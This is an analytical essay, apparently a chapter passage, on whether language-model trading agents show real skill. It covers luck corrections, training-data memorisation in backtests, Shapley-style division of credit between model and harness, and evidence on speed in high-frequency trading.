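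Most published tests are short. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Zhang sells research tools in this area, but fixed the hypotheses and coding rules before starting and released the data. Of the 75 papers that ran a trading test, half deducted no trading costs. The median test lasted 12 months, and a quarter lasted six months or less. To reach significance, an agent needs a Sharpe ratio of 2 over 12 months, 2.8 over six months, and about 4.5 over the 50 trading days used in LiveTradeBench.

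Over four years, an AI agent's builder will probably also have replaced the model several times, so the record covers a series of agents. Agents that make many small, unrelated bets can show skill sooner because their returns are steadier. This is one reason to examine individual decisions, as Wang did.

### Correcting for the number of contestants

When many agents compete, at least one is likely to win by luck, as with the gamblers taking Suleyman's test. Among 100 agents with no skill, there is about a 90% chance that at least one has a t-statistic above 2.

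Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, estimated how well the luckiest funds should appear to perform. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that every fund had a true alpha of zero, and then resampled the months at random 10,000 times. Each draw produced a full ranking of funds determined only by luck. Fama and French compared the real ranking with these and found few funds with enough skill to cover their costs. Because all the funds in a draw share the same months, the method accounts for funds with similar holdings getting lucky together. This matters for language-model agents too, since agents in the same arena often buy the same few assets.

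Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many of the apparent winners were lucky. Their method uses each fund's p-value, which is the chance that an unskilled fund would get a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-values of funds with zero true alpha spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of skilled and harmful funds cluster near 0. Suppose 400 of 1,000 agents have p-values above 0.5. Nearly all of these must have zero alpha, and an equal number of zero-alpha agents should have p-values below 0.5, so about 800 agents have zero alpha. At the 5% level, 2.5% of those 800, or 20 agents, will look significantly good by luck. If 30 agents look significantly good, about ten of them are probably skilled. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers applied the method to 2,076 US share funds and classed about 75% as having zero alpha,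 24% as negative and 0.6% as truly positive after expenses.

A developer who tries 100 prompts and publishes the best has run a contest with 100 entrants, but readers see only one. Zhang found that 23 of the 75 papers reported a number of trials without adjusting for it. In 13 of those papers, the number counted repeat runs of a single design, which measure how much results vary by chance, not how many designs the developer tried. Only seven papers adjusted their results for the number of trials.

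None of Wang's 91 runs had a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction, so there is no winning result for an adjustment to explain. Luck alone would put four or five of 91 independent runs past that threshold.

### Remembering the test period

When an agent is tested on past prices, its model's memory of them works like privileged access, such as a tip about the future. Unlike a real tip, the memory doesn't help in live trading, so the profits it produced in the test disappear.

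Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna could predict if a stock would beat the market around the company's earnings announcement, given only the ticker and the dates. The model was correct in 59.2% of cases before its training cutoff, the point where its training data ends, and in 53.3% of cases after it. It had no prices or news to reason from, so its success before the cutoff most plausibly came from memory.

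Wang's other main example is less convincing by itself. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% afterwards. But a rule that bought before every announcement would have gained about 0.38% per announcement in the two earlier years, 2020 and 2022, and lost 0.33% in 2026. An agent with no memory that tended to buy would have shown the same pattern. The better evidence of memory is that the gain appeared only when the agent could see company names.

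Remembering how stocks moved does not always make a model's trading more profitable. In the 91-run study, GPT-5.6 Luna's recollection of how individual stocks moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their actual movements, yet seeing the names did not improve its forecasts. Zhu and colleagues gave Step-3.5-Flash only a list of stocks and its account details. It traded and lost 0.16% when the list used real tickers, but kept its money in cash when the list used aliases. When it also had market data, real names did not improve its returns, so memory had changed its behaviour but not made it more profitable.

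Test data can also reveal future information, regardless of the model. Many tests match headlines to prices by date, so an agent "trading" at the 4 p.m. close may already have the evening's news. Wang used 2026 data to test a rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when each headline appeared at its real publication time and the trade took place at the next market opening.

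Developers can introduce a similar advantage by testing on stocks such as Tesla and Amazon when they already know that both companies became enormous. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a testing framework called FINSABER to remove this bias. It covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that have since left the market. They retested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% return on Tesla over six months. Over the same six months, Li and colleagues got 19.9% with one model and 5.3% with another.

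On randomly chosen stocks between 2004 and 2024, FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent made 4.5%, while holding the stocks made 6.7%. When Li and colleagues chose stocks that had recently done well, FinAgent made 14.0% a year against 9.9% for holding, though its Sharpe ratio was lower. FINSABER controls the data an agent receives, but the agent's model may still have memorized prices from its training data, which covers those two decades well. Any memorized prices should have helped the agents, so their poor results are more credible than good results would have been.

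In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 studies of agents that trade in backtests, simulations or live markets. Fifty reported testing the agent on later data than they used to develop it. Forty-eight explained how they chose their assets and handled those that had since disappeared, and 47 reported trading costs. Only two of the first 19 studies reported testing on later data, compared with 48 of the 61 added later. Xia and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because they searched for and coded the two groups differently.

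Splitting data by time is not enough for a language model. A developer can tune an agent on 2021 and test it on 2022, but the training data of a model trained in 2025 covers both years. Zhang's audit found 51 papers in which the test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of them did nothing to control for what the model might remember.

### Objections to treating alpha as skill

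Alpha depends on which factors the analyst chooses. In the invented example, adding three factors cut it from 4% to 0.7%. Wang's earnings study examined 88 actual combinations of news type and holding period, and 14 seemed to produce significant returns compared with the S&P 500. Compared with the average of the 56 stocks in the benchmark, only four did, which is about what chance would produce. KTD-Fin's nine styles all come from prices and trading volumes, so none represents industry. An agent that held a lot of bank shares in a good year for banks could therefore receive credit for selection.

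The list of factors also grows over time. Before researchers treated momentum as a factor, a fund that bought recent winners would have had an alpha that Carhart's model later removed. One reasonable answer is to adjust only for factors that a competent standard agent would have known about and could have held cheaply at the time. This standard credits the fund manager who found momentum first, but not an agent that buys recent winners in 2026.

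Alpha also includes any structural advantage. An agent that replaces its portfolio twenty times a year and pays 0.05% less on each purchase and sale has an alpha two percentage points higher than an identical agent on ordinary terms. Speed can have the same effect. Wang found that ten heavily covered US stocks moved an average of 0.40% in the direction of earnings news within about an hour of the headline. Agents that wait for the next market opening cannot capture that move. Agents trading within minutes might not have captured it either, since Wang's smaller sample of minute-by-minute prices showed no reliable gain. Benchmarks and arenas mostly avoid this problem, but in live markets the very high alphas of some high-frequency traders could come from better forecasts, faster connections or both.

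The remaining objection is that choosing exposures can itself take skill. Consider an agent that is fully invested while the market rises 20% and then moves to cash before it falls by the same amount. Most people would call the agent skilled if it did this repeatedly. Wang's method, a regression with a constant β, estimates that the agent was about half invested throughout, in a market that was roughly flat overall, and so counts the 20% gain as alpha. KTD-Fin's method uses each day's holdings, so it counts the gain as common return and reports an alpha of zero. Adjusted figures for the same agent may therefore differ between benchmarks.

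The agents in these studies showed little sign of such timing. In the 2020 crash, Wang's agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Many also tended to avoid fast-growing companies in both 2022 and 2026. This helped in 2022 but earned little in 2026, so it looks more like a habit than a forecast. The style gains in KTD-Fin are harder to dismiss, but all ten agents had them, so replacing one agent with another would have kept most of the benefit.

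The person who writes an agent's prompt, rather than the model, may choose its exposures. Wang added one instruction to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, telling it to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when market conditions were uncertain or poor. In all six comparisons the agent held less in stocks, by an average of 30.3 points, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. The decision that mattered most for risk was therefore made by the prompt's writer, even though the model made the trades.

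## The view that credit belongs to the whole system

Some people conclude from cases like the cash instruction in Wang's experiment that credit belongs to the whole system, not separately to the model or the prompt. The system consists of the model, its data, its commercial terms and its harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries.

A model always acts through a harness, which *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines as three procedures: one builds the model's prompt, one carries out the model's actions and records what happened, and one determines when to stop. The model has access to its earlier trades only if the harness includes them in the prompt.

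The parts can also make each other more valuable, or even create each other, as when access to an ad auction supplies the data for training a bidding agent. And outsiders deal only with the whole system, so a regulator deciding whether an agent may keep trading needs to know what that system does, whichever part is responsible.

### When skill and access raise each other's value

Suppose a firm trades on company news. With a competent standard agent and an ordinary news feed, it breaks even. A more skilled agent would earn $2 million a year on the ordinary feed, and a faster feed would earn $5 million with the standard agent. The firm has both and earns $12 million, because the skilled agent can use more of what the fast feed delivers. (The numbers are invented.)

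The two parts would earn a combined $7 million separately, so the other $5 million of the profit is an interaction effect that requires both. How much credit each part gets depends on how that $5 million is assigned.

| Rule | Skill ($m) | Access ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each part alone | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Loss from removing each part | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Add access first, then skill | 7 | 5 | 12 |
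| Add skill first, then access | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 |

A common test in AI research is to remove one part of a system at a time. Without the skilled agent, the firm would earn $5 million instead of $12 million, so skill seems to be worth $7 million. Without the fast feed, it would earn $2 million, so access seems to be worth $10 million. These values add up to $17 million, more than the firm earned, because removing either part also removes the interaction between them, so the test counts the interaction twice.

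The formula for exposure, structural advantage, skill and luck avoids double counting by changing the position first and the agent second. It counts the whole interaction between position and agent as skill, because it defines skill as how much worse a replacement would do in the same position. Someone who started with the agent and added the feed later would instead credit access with 10.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over every order in which the parts could join. For n parts,

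φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(parts before i, and i) − v(parts before i)],

where v is the result that a set of parts would produce and the sum covers all n! orders. Skill adds 2 if it joins first and 7 if it joins second, so its value is 4.5. Access adds 5 or 10, so its value is 7.5.

*AgentSHAP* (2025), which uses the rule to score an agent's tools, lists four conditions, and only this rule meets all four. The credits must add up to the total (efficiency), parts that contribute equally must get equal credit (symmetry), and a part that never changes the result must get nothing (null player). If an analyst adds two results together, each part's credit for the combined result must equal the sum of its credits for the two (linearity).

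The average gives equal weight to every order in which the parts could be added, so with two parts it splits the interaction equally between them. This split is a convention, though its symmetry makes it look fair. A firm that had owned the feed for years before it bought the agent could reasonably say that only one of the orders happened.

The answer also depends on how the analyst counts the parts. Suppose the analyst counts the fast feed as two parts, a data licence and a fast connection, and neither is worth anything without the other. Skill now adds 2 if it joins first, 2 if it joins second and 7 if it joins last, so its Shapley value falls from 4.5 to about 3.7, even though the firm and its profit haven't changed.

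The analyst must also choose what v measures. In *AgentSHAP*, v is the similarity between the agent's answer with some of its tools and its answer with all of them, so a tool that made every answer worse could score highly. The Shapley values of a trading agent's parts would depend on whether v was profit, risk-adjusted profit or the number of winning trades.

### Splitting a score between model and harness

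Most of the evidence on interaction comes from swapping models and harnesses, because researchers can do this much more easily than they can swap fee terms or data feeds. Most of it also comes from coding and medical tasks, which may not resemble trading.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each of the 25 pairs attempted 107 medical tasks three times. For each kind of task, Wang and colleagues split a run's average score into

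ȳₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ.

Here μ is the average over all runs. The model effect αₘ is how far model m's average lies above or below μ, and βₕ is the same for harness h. The interaction γₘₕ is how much better or worse a pair does than its model and harness effects predict. The remainder, εₘₕₛ, is how far run s of that pair differs from the pair's own average. Because every model ran in every harness equally often, the squares of these terms add up exactly to the total variation in scores:

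SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(interaction) + SS(repeated runs).

On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model.

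No harness was best for every model and task. Codex, Claude Code and a third harness, Hermes, each did best with at least one model on the medical calculation tasks. Most leads were small, and the best harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of 20 combinations of model and task type.

Harnesses often differed most in whether the agent produced an answer at all. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs with a usable answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions the agent answered under every harness, average scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the benefit of a good harness on these tasks came from letting the model deliver an answer it could already produce.

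An interaction's share of variation can understate its importance. In the invented trading firm, the four combinations of skill and access earn $0, $2 million, $5 million and $12 million. The same formula assigns 24% of the variation to skill, 68% to access and only 8% to the interaction, although the interaction accounts for $5 million of the $12 million. The interaction's share is small because the average effects of skill and access each include half of that $5 million. A small interaction share therefore does not show that credit is easy to divide.

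Wang and colleagues also built a harness with three mechanisms that they could switch off separately. One summarises older history, one shows the model its plan on every turn, and one lists all the tools directly instead of making the model search for them. With all three on, GPT-OSS-120B completed 18% of the browser tasks. Switching off only the summaries lowered that score by 17 percentage points, only the plan by 18, and only the direct tool list by 15. These losses add up to 50 points, though the full score was only 18. The results varied a good deal between runs, but this is the same double counting as in the trading firm, here in a real system. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored the same on these tasks with or without the plan.

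### Why estimates of the harness's share differ

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks take many steps and the models are about equally capable. Their best-known example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software-repair tasks. It scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points within SEAL. These figures come from a leaderboard published by the company Morph, and the two harnesses differ in too many ways for the gap to show which feature mattered.

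Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test with three models and three harnesses on 100 software tasks. Changing the harness for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired the SWE-bench Pro tasks and ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the 642 that remained. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The interaction explained another 0.4%, and the remaining 65% was unexplained.

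Much of the contrast arises because the researchers measured different things. Dan and colleagues analysed single attempts, whose success depends mainly on the task and chance. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first, which removes the differences between tasks and much of the chance variation. The published figures allow a rough comparison on that basis, leaving out variation between tasks, variation between repeated runs and unexplained variation.

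| Study | Model (%) | Harness (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 71 | 15 | 15 |
| Dan and colleagues, software tasks | 80 | 9 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, software tasks | 3 | 88 | 9 |

The figures are rounded, and in the two software studies the interaction still contains some random variation. On this basis, the 0.3% for the harness becomes 9%, which is not far from the medical result.

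The remaining gap mostly reflects which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. They built harnesses that ranged from a minimal one, with no retries or checking, to one that checked every step and could return to an earlier state. These choices made large harness effects and small model effects likely. Dan and colleagues used three finished harnesses, and one of their models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the other two. The stronger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could improve their scores only slightly, while Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points across harnesses.

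A harness's share therefore applies only to a particular group of models and harnesses. It also depends on which outcome is measured. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in one harness and 96.0% in another, but used twice as many tokens per solved task in the first. For a firm that pays for those tokens, the choice of harness would affect profits much more than the success rate.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether models would rank in the same order under two different harnesses. They analysed about 30,000 attempts on nine benchmarks and estimated an agreement score, where 1 means the rankings under both harnesses are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The score ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses,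 so the estimates are rough. For example, the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web ran from 0.004 to 0.577.

The same analysis provides some of the best support for the whole-system view. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark when each combination of model and harness was treated as one system, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 when they ranked the models themselves. The lowest figure was for Online-Mind2Web, where even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few harnesses.

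On public leaderboards, too, the ranking of harnesses can change with the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 software tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, depending on the harness. Two harnesses, Agentless and one from EPAM, ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Different teams submitted these entries, so some of the differences may come from how much work a team put into a particular pairing of model and harness.

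### Frameworks and models in Agent Market Arena

Trading studies have tried to make the same split. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which compared four agent frameworks, each running on five models. During August and September 2025, each combination of framework and model decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold each of four assets (Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin and ether), using simulated portfolios and live prices.

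Qian and colleagues concluded that the framework mattered more than the model, but the results of one of the four frameworks, HedgeFundAgent, make that doubtful. It lost 29.15% on Tesla with every model, and its returns on each of the other three assets were also the same across models to two decimal places. Qian and colleagues attribute this steadiness to the way it combines signals from sixteen sub-agents. Returns that match this closely more likely mean that the choice of model had no effect on its trades, perhaps because of a fault or because fixed rules determined them.

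Without HedgeFundAgent, the framework accounts for more of the variation in returns than the model does on Tesla and ether, less on bitcoin, and about the same on BioMarin. Even on Tesla, another framework, InvestorAgent, returned between 10.6% and 40.8% depending on the model.

Some pairings of framework and model stood out. TradeAgent lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while InvestorAgent did best on Tesla with GPT-4.1. Qian and colleagues interpret this as evidence that certain frameworks and models suit each other. The differences could also be luck, since each pair has a single two-month record.

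### A live fleet of trading agents

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report a much larger record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for DXRG, which built both systems they studied. In one, 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency for three weeks. In the other, users created more than 500 agents that traded perpetual futures at live prices from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money.

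The abstract's statement that "agent fixed effects absorb 60% of variance" refers to the leverage that agents chose in the futures system, though a reader could easily think it refers to profit. A fixed effect here is a separate average for each agent, so knowing which agent placed a trade accounts for 60% of the variation in leverage.

An "agent" in this system is also one user's set-up, including a written strategy and settings for risk and trading frequency. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran the same model, Qwen3.7-plus, so the 60% mostly reflects differences between users' choices. Each step up in the risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4, and when users specified leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely.

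Profits showed no such consistency. The correlation between agents' rankings in one period and the next was 0.018, so choosing agents by their past results worked no better than chance. The futures agents as a group lost money even before fees.

Barton and colleagues found large effects from the surrounding software. The harness showed each agent a short list that included the three coins with the biggest recent gains. Agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Coins just above and below the cut-off were otherwise alike, so this is good evidence that the display caused the difference. A programmer's decision to include three top gainers instead of four changed what the agents bought, but that decision did not involve trading skill.

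Losses also depended on how an agent's settings were combined. The exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, a position when its losses use up too much of the money behind it. Agents set to follow momentum and trade at the highest frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Agents that followed momentum at lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions. A regulator who examined only the strategy or only the trading frequency would have missed most of the danger.

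The model seemed to matter less. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although one cost about 25 times as much to run as another. This is only weak evidence that the models are equally good, because none picked trades better than chance and short-term price moves are so noisy that a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

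### What the buyer of one part needs to know

People who want credit divided can accept all of this and still object that the parts of a system rarely stay together. Firms replace models while keeping their harnesses, license data feeds separately and sell agents to customers on different fee terms. Zhang and colleagues accept that a deployed agent is a combination of parts and that its owner should improve it as a whole. But they argue that a comparison of models still has to isolate the model's contribution, because readers use the comparison to choose a model for their own harnesses.

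Some evidence suggests that separate credits are useful for prediction. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each model and each harness its own ability score and estimate the chance of solving a coding task as

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₕ − β),

where θₘ and θₕ are the abilities of the model and harness, β is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A model with ability 1 in a harness with ability 0.5 has a 62% chance on a task of difficulty 1. In a harness with ability −0.5, the chance falls to 38%. The formula has no interaction term, yet Ge and colleagues report that it gives useful predictions for pairs that it has never seen, provided that the model and the harness have each appeared in other pairs.

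*A Game-Theoretic Evaluation Benchmark for Modular Attribution in LLM Agents* (2025) makes a similar case for Shapley values. It uses them to assign separate credit to an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and reports that combining modules with high Shapley values leads to predictable gains.

The most detailed test of components is Liu's *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), which tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that required combining several facts, tools had a Shapley value of 0.177 on a scale where a perfect score is 1, and planning had a value of −0.029. Adding up the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. Allowing for interactions between pairs made the predictions for left-out combinations worse.

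Much of the fit comes from tools alone, so it supports dividing credit less strongly than it appears to. Every combination with tools scored higher than every combination without them. The values also changed with the setting. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.369 to 0.441. A buyer who relied on the small model's results would have left out a component that helped the larger one.

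Liu and colleagues report an even closer fit, with separate harness and model effects explaining 98.9% of the variation in a subset of leaderboard scores. But that subset has only 20 averages, and with ten harnesses and seven models the formula has 16 adjustable numbers, so it would fit closely even if interactions were substantial. Six of the nine interactions that Liu and colleagues tested were statistically significant.

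A buyer needs to know how much a part would add to the system the buyer already has, not a universal division of credit. In the invented example, the skilled agent would add $7 million a year at a firm that owns the fast feed and $2 million at a firm with an ordinary feed. The agent's Shapley value of $4.5 million is wrong for both. If they relied on it, the first firm might turn down a good purchase, and the second might pay more than twice what the agent is worth to it. The seller's record of $12 million is an even worse guide. Shapley values suit problems where the shares have to add up to the total, such as dividing a fixed bonus between the team that built the agent and the team that runs the feed.

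## Whether speed and private information count as skill: evidence from algorithmic trading

High-frequency trading firms run programs that buy and sell large amounts during the day and usually hold little at the end of it. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, studied 85 of these firms in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, between August 2010 and August 2012. The median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.3 and a four-factor alpha of 22% a year. At that Sharpe ratio, a trader reaches a t-statistic of 2 in about eleven weeks, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

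The figures are too high in one respect, because they leave out most of the firms' costs, such as computers and staff. But they also assume that a firm put up the full value of every contract, when the exchange required only about a tenth, so the firms' actual returns on capital were probably several times higher. Rebates can't explain the profits, because there were none on the main contract.

These numbers could reflect speed as well as skill, because a factor model doesn't adjust for speed. The programs in this section are trading algorithms, not language models, and the fastest react in millionths of a second. They are useful here because researchers could measure each firm's speed and compare it with what the firm earned.

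### How a latency race works

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, A and B. On both, the best buyer bids £10.00 and the best seller asks £10.01. A large purchase on A then uses up the cheap offers there, and the best bid on A rises to £10.02. On B, a market maker still has an offer to sell 200 shares at £10.01. Anyone who buys those shares and sells them on A makes £2. (The prices are invented, but £2 is about the average prize in the London races described below.)

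Fast traders see the change on A and each send B an order to buy at £10.01. The market maker sees the same change and sends B a request to cancel the offer. Exchange B processes messages one at a time, roughly in the order they arrive. The trader whose order is processed first makes £2 at the market maker's expense, unless the cancellation is processed before it.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. It requires no forecast or private information, since the price on A is public. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute it to the design of exchanges, which treat time as continuous and process orders one at a time. Under this design, someone wins the race even when everyone has the same information and equipment. If a market maker and five equally fast rivals react at once, the market maker cancels its quote in time only one time in six.

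### Finding the losers in London

Ordinary market data record the orders that traders post, cancel and fill. They omit attempts to buy or cancel that arrive too late, because those attempts change nothing. An observer therefore sees a trade but can't tell whether anyone else was trying to make it.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with message data from the London Stock Exchange, which the UK's financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. The data include every message between traders and the exchange, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late, for all shares in the FTSE 350 index from 17 August to 16 October 2015. After dropping one day with corrupted data, they had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages.

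A race required at least two participants to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. The clock recorded when each message reached the edge of the exchange's network, the last point at which a trader's own speed matters.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races made up about 20% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, but NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) gives an average of 79 millionths, so some races were much slower. Races made up 44% of FTSE 100 volume when Aquilina and colleagues used a looser definition of "the same time", allowing gaps of up to three thousandths of a second.

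Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. The top three won about 55% of the races. The six dominated largely because they entered so many races, and much of the time they were racing each other. Ordinary data doesn't show the losses, so an observer using it would wrongly conclude that these firms almost always beat everyone else. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message reached the exchange slightly before the winner's, but random delays inside the exchange's systems reversed the order.

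Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act like a tax of 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on trading outside them. Traders paid an average of just over 3 basis points to trade immediately, so eliminating races would reduce that cost by about 17%. Market makers could offer better prices if they didn't have to cover their losses to faster traders.

Winning races in UK share trading is worth about £60 million a year. The estimate for share markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year, ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how broadly Aquilina and colleagues define a race. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the UK one because it relies on the assumption that nine weeks of trading on one exchange represent the rest of the world.

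Many small gains can add up to a very steady income. Virtu, a large high-frequency firm, reported only one losing day in 1,238, although its chief executive said that just 51% to 52% of its trades were profitable. This is possible because of the number of trades. A trader who makes 10,000 independent bets of equal size each day and wins 51.5% of them has an expected daily profit three standard deviations above zero, and would lose money on one or two days in 1,238. A record like Virtu's rules out luck as an explanation, but the profits could still come from speed.

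### What speed was worth in Stockholm

The London data measure how much is at stake in races, but not how much of a firm's total revenue depends on speed. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) examines this with data from the Swedish financial regulator. The data cover every trade in 25 large Swedish shares on all trading venues from 2010 to 2014, and identify each trader. Sixteen high-frequency firms traded enough to be included.

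Baron and colleagues measured a firm's latency from cases where another trader accepted one of the firm's posted orders and, within a second, the firm accepted someone else's order for the same share on the same venue. The firm can't control when the first trade happens, so the gap between the two trades shows how quickly it reacts. They used the 0.1th percentile of these gaps, which is close to the firm's fastest possible reaction. By this measure, the fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

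A firm's revenue depended more on its speed relative to other firms than on its absolute speed. After adjusting for strategy and how tightly firms controlled their holdings, Baron and colleagues found that a firm outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day in these shares. A place in the top five added about 15,500, and being the fastest added another 24,600, so the fastest firm earned about 51,000 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five. Once they accounted for these ranks, a firm's actual reaction time had no clear effect on its revenue. Revenue per firm also showed no clear trend over the five years, although the fastest firm became about six times faster.

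Speed rank left most of the variation in revenue unexplained. Reaction time and the month together explained 12% of the differences in monthly revenue, and adding rank raised this to 17%. The figure was 21% with another measure of speed, based on how often a firm was first to post an order at a newly empty price. A firm's revenue in one month explained about 40% of the differences in the next, after Baron and colleagues adjusted for how revenue varied across firms each month. The two calculations aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that firms differed in some lasting way that the speed measures didn't capture. That difference could be skill, but it could also be better data, lower fees or more capital, which would also last from month to month.

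Control over holdings may be a form of skill. Firms whose positions grew large during the day, relative to how much they traded, earned much less. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with earning about 21,000 kronor less a day, close to the additional gain from being the fastest firm. The program determines when to reduce a position, so a replacement program might do it worse. However, speed also makes it easier to get out of a position, and comparing firms can't fully separate the effect of speed from that of skill.

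### The colocation upgrades

Fast firms may also be good at other things, so comparing them with slow firms can exaggerate the value of speed. Baron and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when firms' speed rankings changed. Many exchanges offer colocation, which lets traders pay to put their computers in the same building as the exchange's. Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange introduced faster versions of this service in March 2011 and September 2012.

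Across the two upgrades, a firm rose in the speed ranking in three cases and fell in four. Baron and colleagues compared the last full month before each upgrade with the second full month after it.

| Average per firm | Rose in rank: before | Rose in rank: after | Fell in rank: before | Fell in rank: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (kronor a day) | 9,537 | 52,770 | 31,557 | 32,811 |
| Trading volume (million kronor a day) | 415.9 | 537.4 | 448.6 | 398.1 |
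| Sharpe ratio | 1.47 | 1.68 | 5.50 | 4.70 |

Revenue rose by about 43,000 kronor a day for the firms that moved up and by about 1,300 for those that moved down. This comparison is the closest thing in the Swedish data to changing an agent's position while keeping the agent the same. Baron and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because it rests on seven cases. The firms also chose whether to buy the upgrade, and a firm that bought it may have improved its trading program in the same months.

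Baron and colleagues conclude from the full five years of data that speed helps firms trade more, but not earn more per krona traded. The upgrade figures don't fit that conclusion well. Among firms that upgraded, volume rose by 29% while revenue rose more than fivefold. Dividing average revenue by average volume gives about 23 kronor per million traded before the upgrade and 98 afterwards. Baron and colleagues instead measure revenue per krona as an average of daily ratios. That measure rose for both groups, and the difference between them was not significant.

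With so few cases, the gain could be due to chance, but speed would plausibly raise profit per trade because a faster firm buys more shares just before they rise and cancels more of its own outdated offers. In a separate test, over the ten seconds after an order, prices moved about 16% further in the order's direction when it came from one of the five fastest firms than when it came from a slower firm. An evaluator who saw only these figures might think the fast firms were better forecasters.

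### Whether speed is a skill

Becoming fast takes ability. In the 2020 version of their study, Aquilina and colleagues report that firms spend money on microwave links (signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre), trading programs built into computer chips, space on the rooftops of exchanges, and staff. Virtu's average cost per employee was about $445,000 in 2018. Firms new to trading a Swedish share were slower than established firms, by about 44 milliseconds in their first month and 135 in their second. They also earned less and were more likely to leave. If firms could simply buy speed, more newcomers might have started out fast, although some may have planned to compete in other ways.

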